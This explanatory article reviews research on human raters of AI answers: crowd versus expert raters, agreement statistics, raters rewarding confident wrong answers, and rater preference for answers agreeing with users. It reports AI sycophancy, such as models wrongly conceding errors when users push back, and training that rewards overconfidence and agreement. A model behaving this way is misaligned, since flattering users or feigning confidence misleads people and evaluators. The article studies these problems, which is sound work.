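# Human raters of AI answers: confident errors, agreement with the user, and professional versus crowd judgement

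## How people rate AI answers and how their ratings are scored

In human evaluation of AI answers, people read what a language model has written and record a judgement of it. Developers use these judgements to compare models and to train them to write more of what people rated well. Human judgement is useful because much of what a language model writes, such as summaries, advice, explanations and product descriptions, has no single right wording that a program could check. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports that a single overall score from human raters had become the standard way to evaluate open-ended text.

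People who rate AI answers can make systematic mistakes. They tend to accept false answers that sound confident, and they sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the user. Training a model on such ratings rewards it for confident errors and for agreeing with users who are wrong. How misleading a rating is depends on who gave it and what they were asked to judge.

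### The raters

A crowd rater does paid tasks on an open work platform such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk and has no proven knowledge of the subject. Hosking and colleagues hired crowd raters on Prolific and required only that they be native English speakers with a 100% approval rating from earlier tasks. A professional rater, such as a translator who judges translations or a physician who judges medical advice, has training or practice in the subject. A user voter writes a prompt, reads two answers and votes for one. Public leaderboards rank models by these votes. User voters know best what their question meant, but they often asked it because they did not know the answer.

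Cost usually determines whether crowds or specialists rate answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, assigns simple preferences and fluency to crowds, and technical accuracy and safety to specialists. It adds that a crowd is often the only feasible source for a large set of preferences, such as the set needed to train a model.

Many studies call their professional raters "experts", but the word covers very different people. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to judge the criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and each scientist took only papers they felt qualified to assess. The three experts in *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) were researchers in AI and language processing. They rated machine-written literature surveys on 30 topics, nine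 of them outside computer science, and were not asked to check every technical claim. Hosking and colleagues compared their crowd with three "experts", who were the paper's own authors. The same person's expertise also varies from question to question, so annotators in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) sorted the questions into those within, near and outside their own field. In a further round, they judged answers to questions they had written themselves.

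### Scores, choices and lists of errors

The simplest thing to ask a rater for is a score. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd raters grade each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A score is quick to give, but one rater may give a 4 to an answer that another would give a 3.

Asking raters to choose between two answers avoids that problem, because they only have to compare them. *SurveyLens* (2026) used 30 specialists who held or were completing a doctorate in the relevant field. One group of them saw two texts side by side, labelled "Response A" and "Response B", with every sign of the system behind each text removed. A choice doesn't show how good either answer is, so one answer wins even when both are false.

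Checking answers against a list of errors takes the most work and yields the most information. In the Hosking study, a second group of crowd raters said yes or no to each of ten possible faults, including factual error, irrelevance, self-contradiction, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. Kim and colleagues first asked whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they asked whether it mattered, and if it mattered at all, whether it came with enough evidence.

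Raters do not always judge the items on such a list independently. Hosking and colleagues included decoys, which were answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. A decoy is off topic, but it is no more likely than any other answer to contain false statements, and the instructions told raters to judge factuality in absolute terms. Raters still marked more factual errors in the decoys. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression of an answer made raters more likely to find errors in it.

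### Correctness and preference

Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who is judging, but which answer a rater prefers does by design, and tone, length, layout and tact may all properly count. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to the state a user is in, two outside raters both judged a fifth of the pairs. Their agreement coefficient, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.959 on correctness and 0.551 on which answer should win. Some of that gap may come from the coefficient itself, which tends to be high when nearly all the labels are the same. Agreement dropped in a similar way among the scientists in Kim's study, where pairs agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct and 59.9% of the time on how much it mattered, although the second question left more room to differ because it had three possible answers.

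Researchers still use preference as a stand-in for correctness, first because preferences are faster to collect. Kim's scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes each, while a rater can give a preference after reading two answers. Preferences also work for tasks with no right answer, and they put every kind of task on one scale, which is useful for both ranking and training. The practice relies on the assumption that people who care about truth will prefer the true answer, so their preferences already reflect correctness.

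That holds only when the rater notices the error. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score across 900 texts, most of them from models of 2023 and before. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors, and errors in restating the user's own material, lowered it much less. They suggest, plausibly, that raters look for shortcuts and that fluency is easier to judge than factual accuracy. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the factual-error marks also came from crowd raters, who agreed with one another less on factuality than on any other fault. Such inconsistent marks make the link between factual errors and the overall score look weaker than it is.

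### From choices to scores

A pile of choices has to become a set of scores before anyone can rank models with it. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer (or every AI model) a score, and makes the chance of winning a logistic function of the gap between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of A and B. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A gap of 0.5 gives the stronger side 62%, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only gaps have meaning; adding ten to every score changes nothing. *SurveyLens* used Elo ratings, familiar from chess, which follow the same curve in other units: a gap of 0.5 is about 87 Elo points. The formula has no place for the reason behind a choice. An answer that won because it was true and one that won because it was charming earn the same credit.

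A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Developers train it so that its scores, when put through the Bradley-Terry formula, make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It can then score answers that no person has read, and developers use those scores to train the answering model or to pick the best of several drafts.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when raters' choices are biased. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training just described. In the title, as is usual in AI research, "sycophancy" means a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes even when the belief is false or the judgement poor. Rater sycophancy is a rater's tendency to prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user. It is one suspected cause of sycophancy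 in models.

### Error rates against a reference label

The direct way to test a rater is to compare their verdicts with reference labels. A reference label is the best available verdict on whether an answer is correct, and it may come from running the code, looking up the sources, or asking specialists who work without a time limit. The comparison gives the rater's true positive rate, which is the share of correct answers they accept as correct, and their false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers they accept as correct.

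A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between two raters. If 90 of 100 answers are right and 10 are wrong, a rater who accepts all 100 matches the reference label 90 times. A rater who accepts 81 of the right answers and 1 of the wrong ones also matches it 90 times. But the first rater has a false positive rate of 100% and the second has a rate of 10%, so only the second is useful for keeping out wrong answers.

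Medical statistics calls the true positive rate sensitivity, and one minus the false positive rate specificity. Kim and colleagues report both for an AI judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity was 96.8%, so its false positive rate was 3.2%.

All this assumes that there is a correct answer. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) treats the median expert rating as the truth for some of its measures, but argues that such measures are of little use on subjective tasks, where agreement among raters is more informative. Reference labels can be imperfect even on factual matters. Hosking and colleagues labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves and acknowledge that these labels were not strictly unbiased.

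### Agreement between raters

Reference labels are expensive, so most studies report how well raters agree with each other instead. Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two raters gave the same label. It can be misleadingly high when one label is rare. The computational linguist Artstein describes a text of 19,000 words and symbols in which about 200 mark the renaming of a gene. If two annotators each picked out 200, with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

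Corrected coefficients subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 share one form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance. An invented table of 100 answers shows by how much.

| | Rater 2: "correct" | Rater 2: "wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: "correct" | 83 | 8 | 91 |
| Rater 1: "wrong" | 7 | 2 | 9 |
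| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The raters agree on 83 + 2 answers, so percent agreement is 85%.

Kappa compares the raters' actual agreement with the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at their usual rates without reading the answers. Rater 1 says "correct" 91% of the time and rater 2 says it 90% of the time. By chance, they would both say "correct" on 0.91 × 0.90 = 81.9% of answers and both say "wrong" on 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.9%, for a total agreement of 82.8%. Their actual agreement is 2.2 points higher, out of a possible 17.2, so kappa is about 0.13.

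AC1 uses the average rate at which the raters say "correct", here q = 0.905. Chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), or 17.2%, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.172) / (1 − 0.172), or about 0.82. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) explains that Gwet counts as chance only the agreement that arises when a rater is unsure and labels at random. Random labels would be spread evenly over "correct" and "wrong", so lopsided totals suggest that the raters guessed little. AC1's chance term never exceeds one half and shrinks as one label comes to dominate, while kappa's grows towards one.

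Statisticians call it the kappa paradox when raters agree often but kappa is low. It is common in ratings of AI output, where most items are acceptable. When pairs of Kim's scientists judged whether human reviewers' criticisms were correct, they agreed on 84.7%, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81, close to the figures in the invented table. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three specialists agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067.

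Wongpakaran and colleagues, Gwet among them, conclude that AC1 is the better measure because it stays close to percent agreement whatever the mix of labels. But AC1 can also be high when raters agree only by chance. Two raters who each say "correct" at random on 90% of answers, without reading any, will agree 82% of the time; their kappa is 0 and their AC1 is 0.78. In the Wongpakaran study, two clinicians agreed on seven of eight patients but never both found the disorder in the same person, and their AC1 was 0.858 against a kappa of 0. A high AC1 means that raters usually give the same label, but if their kappa is low, they have shown little ability to pick out the same exceptions. That ability is important to measure when the exceptions are the wrong answers. Of the 17 answers that at least one rater rejected in the invented table, both rejected only 2.

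Neither raw agreement nor a chance-corrected coefficient is enough on its own, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both. Reporting the full table of ratings is better still. The verbal grades often attached to these numbers, such as "slight" for values up to 0.20 and "almost perfect" for values above 0.80, are less trustworthy. Landis and Koch proposed them for kappa and, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, acknowledged that they were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1, though Kim and colleagues do so.

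Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). It works for any number of raters, for labels or graded scores, and for tables with gaps, so it is convenient for crowd work, where different people rate different items. For two raters and two labels it is close to kappa, and on the invented table it is also about 0.13.

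None of these coefficients measures accuracy. Suppose a reference label shows that the only wrong answers in the table are the 2 that both raters rejected. Neither rater has accepted a wrong answer, so both have a false positive rate of zero. Now suppose that 20 answers are wrong, made up of those 2, 12 of the 83 that both raters accepted, and 6 of the 15 on which they split, with each rater accepting 3 of the 6. Each rater has now accepted 15 of the 20 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 75%. Agreement, kappa, AC1 and alpha are the same in both cases because they are calculated only from the raters' verdicts. Both raters may well have accepted the 12 wrong answers for the same reason, and a third rater with the same weakness would accept them too.

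## Why confident wrong answers get good ratings

Many raters trust an answer more when it is assertive, meaning that it sounds confident, whether or not it is right. Noticing an answer's tone takes no effort, unlike checking its facts, so raters who lack time or knowledge judge by tone instead. The impression the tone leaves then affects how hard they look for errors.

### The cost of checking

Crowd raters have little time to check facts. Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 for each pair of answers they searched for errors. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time the rater had to read the prompt and both answers, look for at least seven kinds of fault in each, and check the facts on Wikipedia or Google. Other raters gave only an overall score. They earned £0.30 a pair, which at that hourly rate covered less than a minute and a half,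 and their instructions did not mention checking facts. Neither group earned more for catching an error.

More time would not help every rater, because a rater has to doubt a claim before looking it up, and someone new to the subject often has no reason to doubt it.

### A test with hidden instructions

Hosking and colleagues tested how much tone matters by having five models from 2023 write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles, without telling the raters about the style instructions. They told the models to write some answers "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if they knew the topic very well, and others with caution and uncertainty, as if the topic were unfamiliar. They requested long words and technical terms for a third set, and short words that would suit a child for a fourth. A fifth set had no style instruction.

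Three separate groups of crowd raters judged the 1,500 answers. As in the earlier experiment, one group scored overall quality and another marked errors. The third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. A confident style might change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers checked the crowd's marks against their own 300 labels for each type of error. The cautious instruction raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the figures below exclude refusals.

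| Hidden style instruction | Answers the crowd marked as factually wrong | Answers the authors found factually wrong | Wrong answers the crowd missed (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If every assertive answer the crowd marked as wrong really was wrong, the crowd caught 2.2 of every 24.6 wrong answers and missed 91%. The true share missed is higher if any of the marked answers were correct.

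By the authors' count, assertive answers were about twice as likely as cautious ones to contain a factual error, but the crowd marked them as wrong less than a third as often. Complexity had less effect, and the crowd's count of factual errors did not vary significantly with it.

Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because raters also missed errors they could have caught without looking anything up. For example, some answers misstated the user's prompt, which a rater could catch by comparing the two texts on the screen. The authors found this fault in 19.3% of assertive answers, but the crowd marked it in 2.6%. For cautious answers, the figures were 14.6% and 8.5%. The crowd even overlooked repetition, marking it in 1.2% of assertive answers while the authors found it in 10.5%.

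The pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The researchers knew what they were testing when they labelled the answers. If they spread their 300 labels evenly over the five batches, each batch had about 60, and the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is only seven or eight wrong answers. The crowd's figures also probably understate what individual raters noticed. The earlier experiment whose set-up this one followed used only the most common verdict on each answer, so an error that only one rater in four caught was not counted. The instructions changed more than the tone, since cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. The researchers give this as the reason for their lower error rate.

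Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness. The correlation was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Different people rated quality and assertiveness, so one rater's mood cannot explain the link. But the correlation does not show that assertiveness raised the quality scores. Good answers may sound more assertive, or another property, such as detail, may raise both ratings. The wording of the question may also have strengthened the correlation, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a good answer is usually persuasive.

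The hidden instructions give better evidence of causation because the researchers assigned them and the raters never saw them. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than those written with no instruction, and cautious answers scored worst. Factual errors lowered overall scores only a little. A confident wrong answer can therefore outscore a hesitant right one, and training on these scores can reward a model for sounding confident.

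### First impressions

The off-topic decoys in the Hosking study also show how a rater's impression of an answer affects the search for errors. Raters scored the decoy below the answer beside it more than 97% of the time, so they had clearly noticed that something was wrong. They marked extra factual errors in the decoys and also more self-contradictions, even though pairing a text with the wrong prompt cannot make it contradict itself.

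Raters did not mark more repetition, refusals or bad formatting in the decoys. Those faults are easy to see, so raters have less need to rely on a general impression. First impressions seem to matter most when the evidence takes work to find. But raters also missed repetition in assertive answers, which suggests that a good impression can make them overlook obvious faults too.

The decoys created only bad impressions. Good impressions may have the opposite effect and make raters search less. This is an inference, but the low error counts for assertive answers are consistent with it.

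The order of the tasks may also matter. Overall scores followed the errors more closely when raters had first gone through the list of errors than when they had never seen it. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that the list drew attention to the errors. Raters may also have wanted their score to match the marks they had just made.

### Hedges and length

A later study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), separated the effect of wording from the effect of length. 301 people recruited on Prolific each saw 40 questions, either exam questions or trivia, with a model's answer and explanation. They estimated the probability that each answer was right. For the exam questions, the model chose an answer before writing an explanation for it, so wrong answers came with reasons too.

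People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. For the exam questions, the internal probability was the one the model assigned to its chosen answer over the alternatives. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, which the explanations did not convey.

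In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the certainty and length of the explanations. Each began by stating that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and was either long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short, or just the answer with that phrase (a median of 9 words). Each step up in stated certainty raised people's confidence in the answers, for every model and both types of question. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but people who read the long versions were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read only the answer with the phrase (0.54 against 0.57).

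Most participants did not know the subjects. When they answered the exam questions themselves, they agreed with the model's answer 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not detectably better at judging the model's answers. For the trivia questions, the instructions also told people not to look anything up.

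People in the study estimated whether an answer was correct, not how good it was, so the study tests ratings only indirectly. That probably makes the result more worrying, because the task directed their attention to correctness and they still relied on length. Their overconfidence is harder to interpret because the questions were chosen to cover the whole range of model confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people used to better performance would naturally guess too high. The measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones avoids this problem because it does not depend on how many answers were right.

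An answer can gain people's trust without claiming certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries. The participants saw only the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI system, such as "I think it's", and chose between relying on it and looking the answer up later. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. They relied on openings that expressed certainty nearly 90% of the time, and on plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often.

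These participants could judge only by the phrase, so its effect is probably smaller in a full answer. But Zhou and colleagues also examined the preference data that developers use in training, in which raters compared whole texts, and found a bias against expressions of uncertainty. An answer that expresses doubt may therefore be rated below a more confident one, even when the doubt is justified.

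### Whether confident wording is a useful clue

If models hedged only when they were likely to be wrong, trusting the more confident answer would be a good strategy for a rater who could not check the facts. Steyvers and colleagues showed this by keeping only the judgements from their second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that selection, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although their own answers to the exam questions did not improve.

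In tests that Zhou and colleagues ran in 2023, models' confident answers were right more often than their doubtful ones. The researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, using 49 different prompts, most of which asked for expressions of certainty or doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. If a rater compares one randomly drawn answer of each kind and exactly one is right, it will be the confident one about 70% of the time. A rater who trusts confident answers will therefore do better than one who guesses, but will also accept the 47% of confident answers that were wrong.

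Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, compared how assertive a model's writing sounds with the model's internal certainty. They had people rate how assertive texts sounded, trained a model to predict those ratings, and applied it to explanations that GPT-4 had written about whether political statements were true. How assertive an explanation sounded to people correlated only weakly with GPT-4's internal certainty. When that certainty was low, the explanations still sounded much too sure.

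Newer models, which reason at length before they answer, still have this problem. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the language of seven models for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. One small DeepSeek model got 76.2% of a set of legal questions right, but only 6.3% of a set of very hard expert questions. Its decisiveness was 0.67 on the legal questions and 0.68 on the expert ones, so a reader who judged by tone would have trusted it equally on both.

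A model can also sound less confident than it is. Gani and colleagues compared a version of Llama 3.1 with a copy given extra training in step-by-step reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the copy scored 0.46 for decisiveness, compared with 0.80 for the original, although its measured internal confidence was slightly higher. The copy had picked up a hesitant style, full of second thoughts, that did not reflect greater uncertainty. Prompts asking for honest expressions of confidence barely changed the mismatch.

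The study by Gani and colleagues is limited evidence about ratings. They scored the models' reasoning, while raters often see only a final answer, and they studied only models whose weights anyone can download, most of them small. The results still suggest that the link between tone and accuracy varies with the model, the training and the task. A rater comparing two anonymous answers can't know how strong that link is.

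### The number of claims

Detail can impress a reader as much as confident wording does, and current AI systems produce a lot of detail. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with people at changing others' views on British policy in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinion further than champion debaters did. In a separate test, they were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations for a charity.

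The systems were more persuasive than the human persuaders even though they used fewer words of emphasis. They also used fewer hedges, so they relied on plain statements, which people in Zhou's study had trusted almost as much as claims of certainty. Adjusting for these differences in wording did not reduce the systems' advantage.

The number of factual claims in a conversation did predict persuasion. The AI systems made about 37 on average. When the researchers limited a system to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI. The limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Averaging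 over groups removes most of the differences between individual conversations, so the link is probably much weaker for any one person.

The participants seldom noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to the participant's feeling of having learned a lot. The participants were judging a conversation partner rather than rating an answer, and they had not been told to check anything. But a rater who scores how informative an answer is relies on much the same feeling of having learned from it.

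The donation test also showed something like the first-impression effect. Participants rated the AI above the fundraisers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that participants' general sense of having been convinced raised all the ratings.

These results suggest that some of what looks like trust in tone in Hosking's experiment may be trust in detail. An instruction to write as if very knowledgeable could well produce more claims as well as a firmer tone, and the cautious answers did contain fewer claims. Detail cannot explain the whole effect, though, because stated certainty changed people's estimates in the Steyvers study even when the researchers varied length separately.

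### How confident speakers lose credit

Psychologists have studied the same habit in how people judge one another. They call it the confidence heuristic, the rule of thumb that whoever sounds more confident knows more. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments with college students. The students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser's estimates matched the outcomes reasonably well, while the other's were too extreme. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in two of the experiments his confidence affected how much they thought he knew.

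Other experiments show that the preference can reverse. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that a mistake damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. In one experiment, which the British Psychological Society summarised, participants read the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident. At first they believed the confident one, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own actions earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible.

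MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney offer an explanation for both results. When people have nothing else to go on, they treat confidence as a sign of being right. When they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy, which is called calibration, they use that instead. A well-calibrated speaker sounds sure only when they are likely to be right.

Not everyone uses calibration in this way. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults discredited poorly calibrated speakers while five- and six-year-olds did not, although the children did consider confidence and accuracy. Adults also differ from one another. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers could also appear more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as they varied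 it more between predictions, which suggests that they know which predictions are safe.

These findings may not carry over to AI. Both Tenney and colleagues and Price and Stone used college students as participants, and all the speakers were people. Readers may hold a confident machine to a different standard than a confident witness.

### When the rater can check

Assertiveness misleads people most when they cannot see the speaker's errors. The participants in the witness experiment changed their minds only after someone told them about the mistakes. Crowd raters usually read an answer once and never learn whether it was right. Comparisons also often hide which model wrote each answer, so even a rater who catches a confident error cannot trust that model less the next time.

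Zhou and colleagues ran a version of their capitals game that supplied this missing feedback. People played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. In one group, the system expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Its wording matched its accuracy from then on, but this group's scores stayed lower in the later rounds, probably because the players had learned from the feedback to distrust confident openings and kept doing so after these became reliable.

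How far assertiveness distorts a rating therefore depends on the rater and the task as well as the answer. A programmer can run code and see it fail, however confident the explanation. Someone asking about an unfamiliar illness has little to go on besides the wording, as do many people who vote on public leaderboards. Being able to check helps only if the rater does it. Hosking's raters could search the web and see the prompt, but they still missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

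## Why raters reward answers that agree with the user

Suppose a user writes that it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker and asks an AI model to comment. One answer agrees and describes the danger, while another explains that the belief is a myth. A rater who prefers the first answer shows rater sycophancy, and might do so for at least three reasons.

The rater may share the user's mistake. If both believe that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous, the rater will think an answer that agrees is correct. Another rater may suspect that the user is wrong but find agreement kinder, especially if the user has written about their feelings or their own behaviour. A third may have no opinion and be unable to tell a well-argued false answer from a true one, so a fluent paragraph about startled sleepwalkers falling downstairs could easily persuade them.

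The remedy depends on why the rater chose the answer that agrees with the user. Raters who know the subject won't share the user's mistake, and raters who can look things up have some protection against a misleading argument. But neither knowledge nor a search engine will change the choice of a rater who thinks correcting people is rude. Only that rater prefers agreement itself. Raters who share the mistake or are misled by the argument might well have chosen the false answer even if the user had expressed no opinion.

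### What raters' past choices rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues showed that five AI assistants of the time often gave way to users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The developers of all five had used human ratings in training, so the researchers then looked for a cause in those ratings.

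They drew 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowd raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, funnier or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃))

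Each x is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are level. Each w is the weight of that feature. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, but here named features make up the score gap. A weight of 0.24 raises the chance that a rater picks the answer with more of that feature from 50% to 56%. The researchers also assumed that most weights are close to zero, so a feature needed consistent support in the data to get a large weight.

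The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from fitting. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the 23 features captured most of what was predictable about these raters' choices.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the features that best predicted which answer raters chose. In some re-runs an authoritative tone was a better predictor, which fits the evidence that assertive answers get good ratings. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and this conflicts with favouring agreement only when the user is wrong.

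It is hard to say how much of the reward for agreement was bias. GPT-4 judged truthfulness without reference labels, so it may have missed that one answer was more accurate. If that answer also agreed with a user who was right, the raters' preference for it would be attributed to agreement instead of accuracy. The feature also covers agreement with a user's preferences, and giving a vegetarian recipe to someone who asked for one is good service rather than flattery.

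### Corrections against persuasive falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues ran a second study in which the user was always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, and a podcast on health myths. The researchers generated the rest with GPT-4, and one of them checked these. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

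Crowd raters chose the better of two answers, one that corrected the user's misconception and explained why it was wrong, and one that argued for it. A model wrote the false answers under instructions to deceive subtly and convincingly. To make them more persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 drafts and used a reward model to pick the best. Five raters judged each pair, giving 1,330 choices in all. They saw only the prompt and the two answers, and were told not to check facts elsewhere.

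The raters usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Difficulty was measured by the probability that Claude 2 gave to a misconception being true. The easiest group included the claims that climate change is a hoax and that sound can travel through a vacuum. The hardest included the claims that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational and that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous.

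Kindness probably had little to do with these choices, because the raters were not the people who held the beliefs, and few of the beliefs were personal. Sharma and colleagues expected this distance to make the ratings more reliable than usual. The remaining explanations are that some raters shared the misconception and some were persuaded by the argument for it. The drop on harder items fits both, since a belief that a model rates as plausible is likely to be widely held and easy to defend. Asking the raters beforehand whether they believed each statement would have distinguished between these explanations.

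Part of the drop may also come from the list of misconceptions. The researchers warn that some of the "misconceptions" may be true, and these seem to cluster among the hardest items. One of the hardest is the claim that processed and junk food make modern diets worse than older ones, which a sensible rater might defend. The difficulty scale is also coarse, because Claude 2 gave about three-quarters of the items a probability below 1%.

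The researchers tested the reward model used in training Claude 2, which had learned partly from human ratings, on the same pairs. It scored the false answer higher in 45% of the hardest cases. When the correction was only a short denial, such as "That seems wrong to me", it scored the false answer higher 95% of the time. The 95% is weak evidence of a bias toward agreement, because the false answer was a full paragraph and the correction a single sentence, and even a correct answer serves the user badly if it explains nothing.

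### When agreement is the right answer

Users are often right, so a rater who cares only about truth will often prefer the answer that agrees with them. If a rater compares 100 pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing, and the user is right in 80 of them, a perfect rater will prefer the agreeing answer 80 times. Counting how often raters prefer the more agreeable answer therefore cannot show a bias. To find one, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the user is wrong.

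In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at the technology company Meta counted agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. They took three public collections of human choices and kept the conversations in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded cases. A language model labelled each claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. It then rated each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them.

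The collections differ in who did the rating:

- HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma's 15,000 pairs, comes from crowd raters who played the part of the user.
- Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where user voters compare two answers, usually from different models.
- Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries, who each chose among four answers. Its purpose is to study how values differ between people.

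For each collection, the researchers took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The two answers were equally agreeable in the remaining 39.6%.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
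|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
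| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps understate raters' preference for agreeable answers because they include pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable. Among pairs that differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% is slightly above the maximum of about 56% that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Sharma's model held other features constant, while these win rates are not adjusted for length, detail or tone.

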